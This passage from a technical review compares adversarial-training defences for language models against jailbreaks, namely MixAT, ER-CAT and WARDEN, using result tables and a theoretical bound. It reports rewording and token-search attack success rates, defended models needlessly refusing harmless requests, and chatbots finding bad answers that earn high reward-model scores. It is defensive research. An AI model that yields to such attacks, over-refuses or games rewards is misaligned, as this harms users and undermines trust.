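Small changes to a request's vectors cover few of the ways to reword it. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) therefore have another language model reword the harmful request in half of the training batches, and start the vector attack from the reworded version. In the other half, the attack starts from the original request. A variant they call DualAT, which trains on rewordings and vector attacks separately, generally worked less well.

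They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, asked directly and under six attacks. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. AutoAttack applies the same worst-case rule to images. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The chat score is out of 100. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 prompts written to detect needless refusals.

| Training | MMLU | Chat score | Harmless requests answered | Most successful attempt | At least one success |
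|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.2% | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 50.2 | 33.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 54.8% | 55.5 | 50.8% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| rewordings only | 56.4% | 54.1 | 94.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 56.1% | 54.2 | 47.2% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 54.3 | 74.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some token-search attacks | 55.9% | 54.6 | 56.4% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

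R2D2 completely stopped the token-search attack used in its training, but a rewording attack succeeded on 65% of requests. Training only on rewordings left the model vulnerable to token search instead. Image classifiers similarly lose robustness when an attacker switches from the l-infinity norm to the l2 norm. MixAT gives much better protection across the two kinds of attack, and none of the rewording attacks succeeded against it on this model.

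The exam scores hardly differ between rows, while the share of harmless requests answered varies from 34% to 99%. Over-refusal was worse on the other models. MixAT lowered the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 90% to 25% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from at least 98% on both models to 40.0% and 47.2%, respectively.

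MixAT lets a developer adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. It stores the changes from training as an addition to the original weights, and multiplying this addition by a factor between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the fully trained one. On Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 led to many more refusals.

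As with image classifiers, adversarial training works better when the attacks target the current network. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama-3. Generating new attacks during training was still affordable. They put the cost of one Zephyr run at about $11 for MixAT, $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. R2D2 therefore cost about ten times as much as CAT, a far smaller difference than in their number of passes.

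### Why vector changes might help against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of this kind of training. It replaces the language model with a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear steps. The prompt consists of N points with their values, followed by one more point whose value the model has to predict. An embedding matrix turns each point into a vector, which the attacker may move by up to ε during training. During testing, the attacker may instead move the last M points themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for adding text to a prompt.

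They prove that the error under the test attack is at most

C₁ × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, so training on vectors helps against an attack on the input. The formula for the trained model shows how. Training adds a multiple of ε² inside a matrix inverse, as ridge regression does, and this makes the prediction respond less to every point in the prompt.

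The bound provides only a limited guarantee. With a fixed embedding matrix, a huge ε would make the model predict zero for every input. No attack could change this prediction, but it would be useless, and its error would be included in the constant C₂. The proof also uses a simplified training loss that is never smaller than the real one. Unlike the model in the proof, real language models have many non-linear layers and produce text instead of a number.

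Fu and Wang concluded from the formula that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a term to the CAT loss that penalises the spread of the singular values. The table gives a usefulness score and success rates for a token-search attack. The usefulness score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model.

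| Model | Attack success: original, CAT, ER-CAT | Preferred answers: original, CAT, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0%, 23.6%, 15.6% | 86.7%, 67.5%, 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |

CAT badly damaged Mistral's answers here. ER-CAT reversed some of the damage on Vicuna and Mistral but made Llama-3.1's answers worse. The penalty may not be the cause of the improvements, because ER-CAT also lowered the weight on the refusal loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which by itself should preserve more usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold changed the results without any clear trend.

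### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the losses of all its attacked examples equally, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may hardly affect training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let a second adversary choose the weights of the examples. It makes the weighted loss as high as possible, but the weights may differ from equal ones only by a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that TRADES applies to probabilities. Their method, WARDEN, works out to giving each example with loss L a weight proportional to

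e^(L / (λ + κ)),

where κ is a small constant for stability and λ sets how strongly the hard examples count. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the hard one gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. If it is 1, the hard one gets 71%. The best version of WARDEN recalculates λ for every batch and leaves the attack itself unchanged.

The table compares this version with the methods it builds on. Attack success is the average over direct requests and three attacks. The harmless requests are a simpler set of 40.

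| Model and method | Attack success, without and with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1%, 20.6% | 97.5%, 95.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6%, 12.1% | 97.5%, 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0%, 5.8% | 100%, 95.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3%, 4.5% | 100%, 100% |

CAPO made Mistral much more robust, with little downside. Zephyr, however, now refused about half of the harmless requests, so its lower attack success may partly come from refusing more requests of every kind. Another version of CAPO, which learns λ gradually, lowered attack success on Llama-3 to zero, but the model answered only 65% of the harmless requests.

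The tests leave out the attacks that worked best against CAT in the MixAT comparison. The three omitted attacks, which reword the request, succeeded on 40% or more of requests, while the attacks that Zhang and colleagues also used each succeeded on at most 5%. WARDEN may help against the rewording attacks too, but its average over four easier tests doesn't show whether it does.

### How far to trust the figures

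Two teams tested what appear to be the same released Zephyr models with the same rewording attack and got opposite results. Xhonneux and colleagues report a success rate of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while Dékány and colleagues report 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both used 40 requests from the same benchmark, though the second team left out those about copyrighted text. The attack uses another language model to write the prompts, so its success rate can vary widely with its settings and with chance.

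Forty requests are also very few compared with the 10,000 images RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and an attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%. Dékány and colleagues repeated some tests on more requests and found mostly the same ranking, which supports large differences such as the one between MixAT and CAT, but not differences of two or three points.

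Later tests by other teams have tended to be less favourable. The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released answered 99.8% of harmless requests in their own test, but 63.6% in the MixAT comparison, which uses harder harmless requests. In that comparison, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, whereas none of the six attacks in the original paper had succeeded on more than 6.8%. Dékány and colleagues then retrained the model with the published code, and at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests.

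The defences are also more likely to fail when an attacker can try repeatedly, because the attacker needs only one harmful answer. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from a MixAT model. More random sampling hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers, but it raised the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful.

Rando and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in the weakness of automatic attacks on language models. Gradient attacks on image classifiers find worse inputs than people do, so developers can run strong tests automatically, but people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. A developer who trains and tests with automatic attacks may therefore miss the worst ones, and a low attack success rate is an even looser bound on the worst case than it is for image classifiers. They accept that newer models are harder to attack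 on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved. They advise researchers who want to understand robustness to study narrower problems with exact definitions, like the one the fixed pixel budget once provided.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, where an attack's success can be measured without judging harm. For example, an attack on a search system succeeds if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one. The researchers found that current adversarial training methods often fail against attacks not included in training, and that combining several methods gives broader protection. They also applied adversarial training to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it learns. Chatbots trained with these reward models found fewer ways to earn high scores with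 bad answers. The researchers used attacks of up to 512 editing steps because shorter attacks made models look more robust than they were.

### Normalised features in language models

The dense retriever, one kind of search model in that study, compares a query with a passage by the cosine between their vectors. Training divides this cosine by a temperature of 0.01, which is equivalent to the output layer of hypersphere embedding with a scale of 100 and no margin. Tamber and colleagues vary the attacks used in training but not the normalisation, so their results do not show whether using cosines makes a model more robust.

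CAT, latent adversarial training, MixAT, ER-CAT and WARDEN do not normalise the model's features or add an angular margin either. They therefore provide no evidence about nGPT, a 2024 transformer that keeps its internal vectors at length one and was designed for faster training. Normalising would make the budget of continuous adversarial training easier to interpret, because a change of 5% of a vector's length could turn any token's vector by at most about 3°. Normalised features alone gave CLIP no protection, which suggests that a normalised language model would still need adversarial training.
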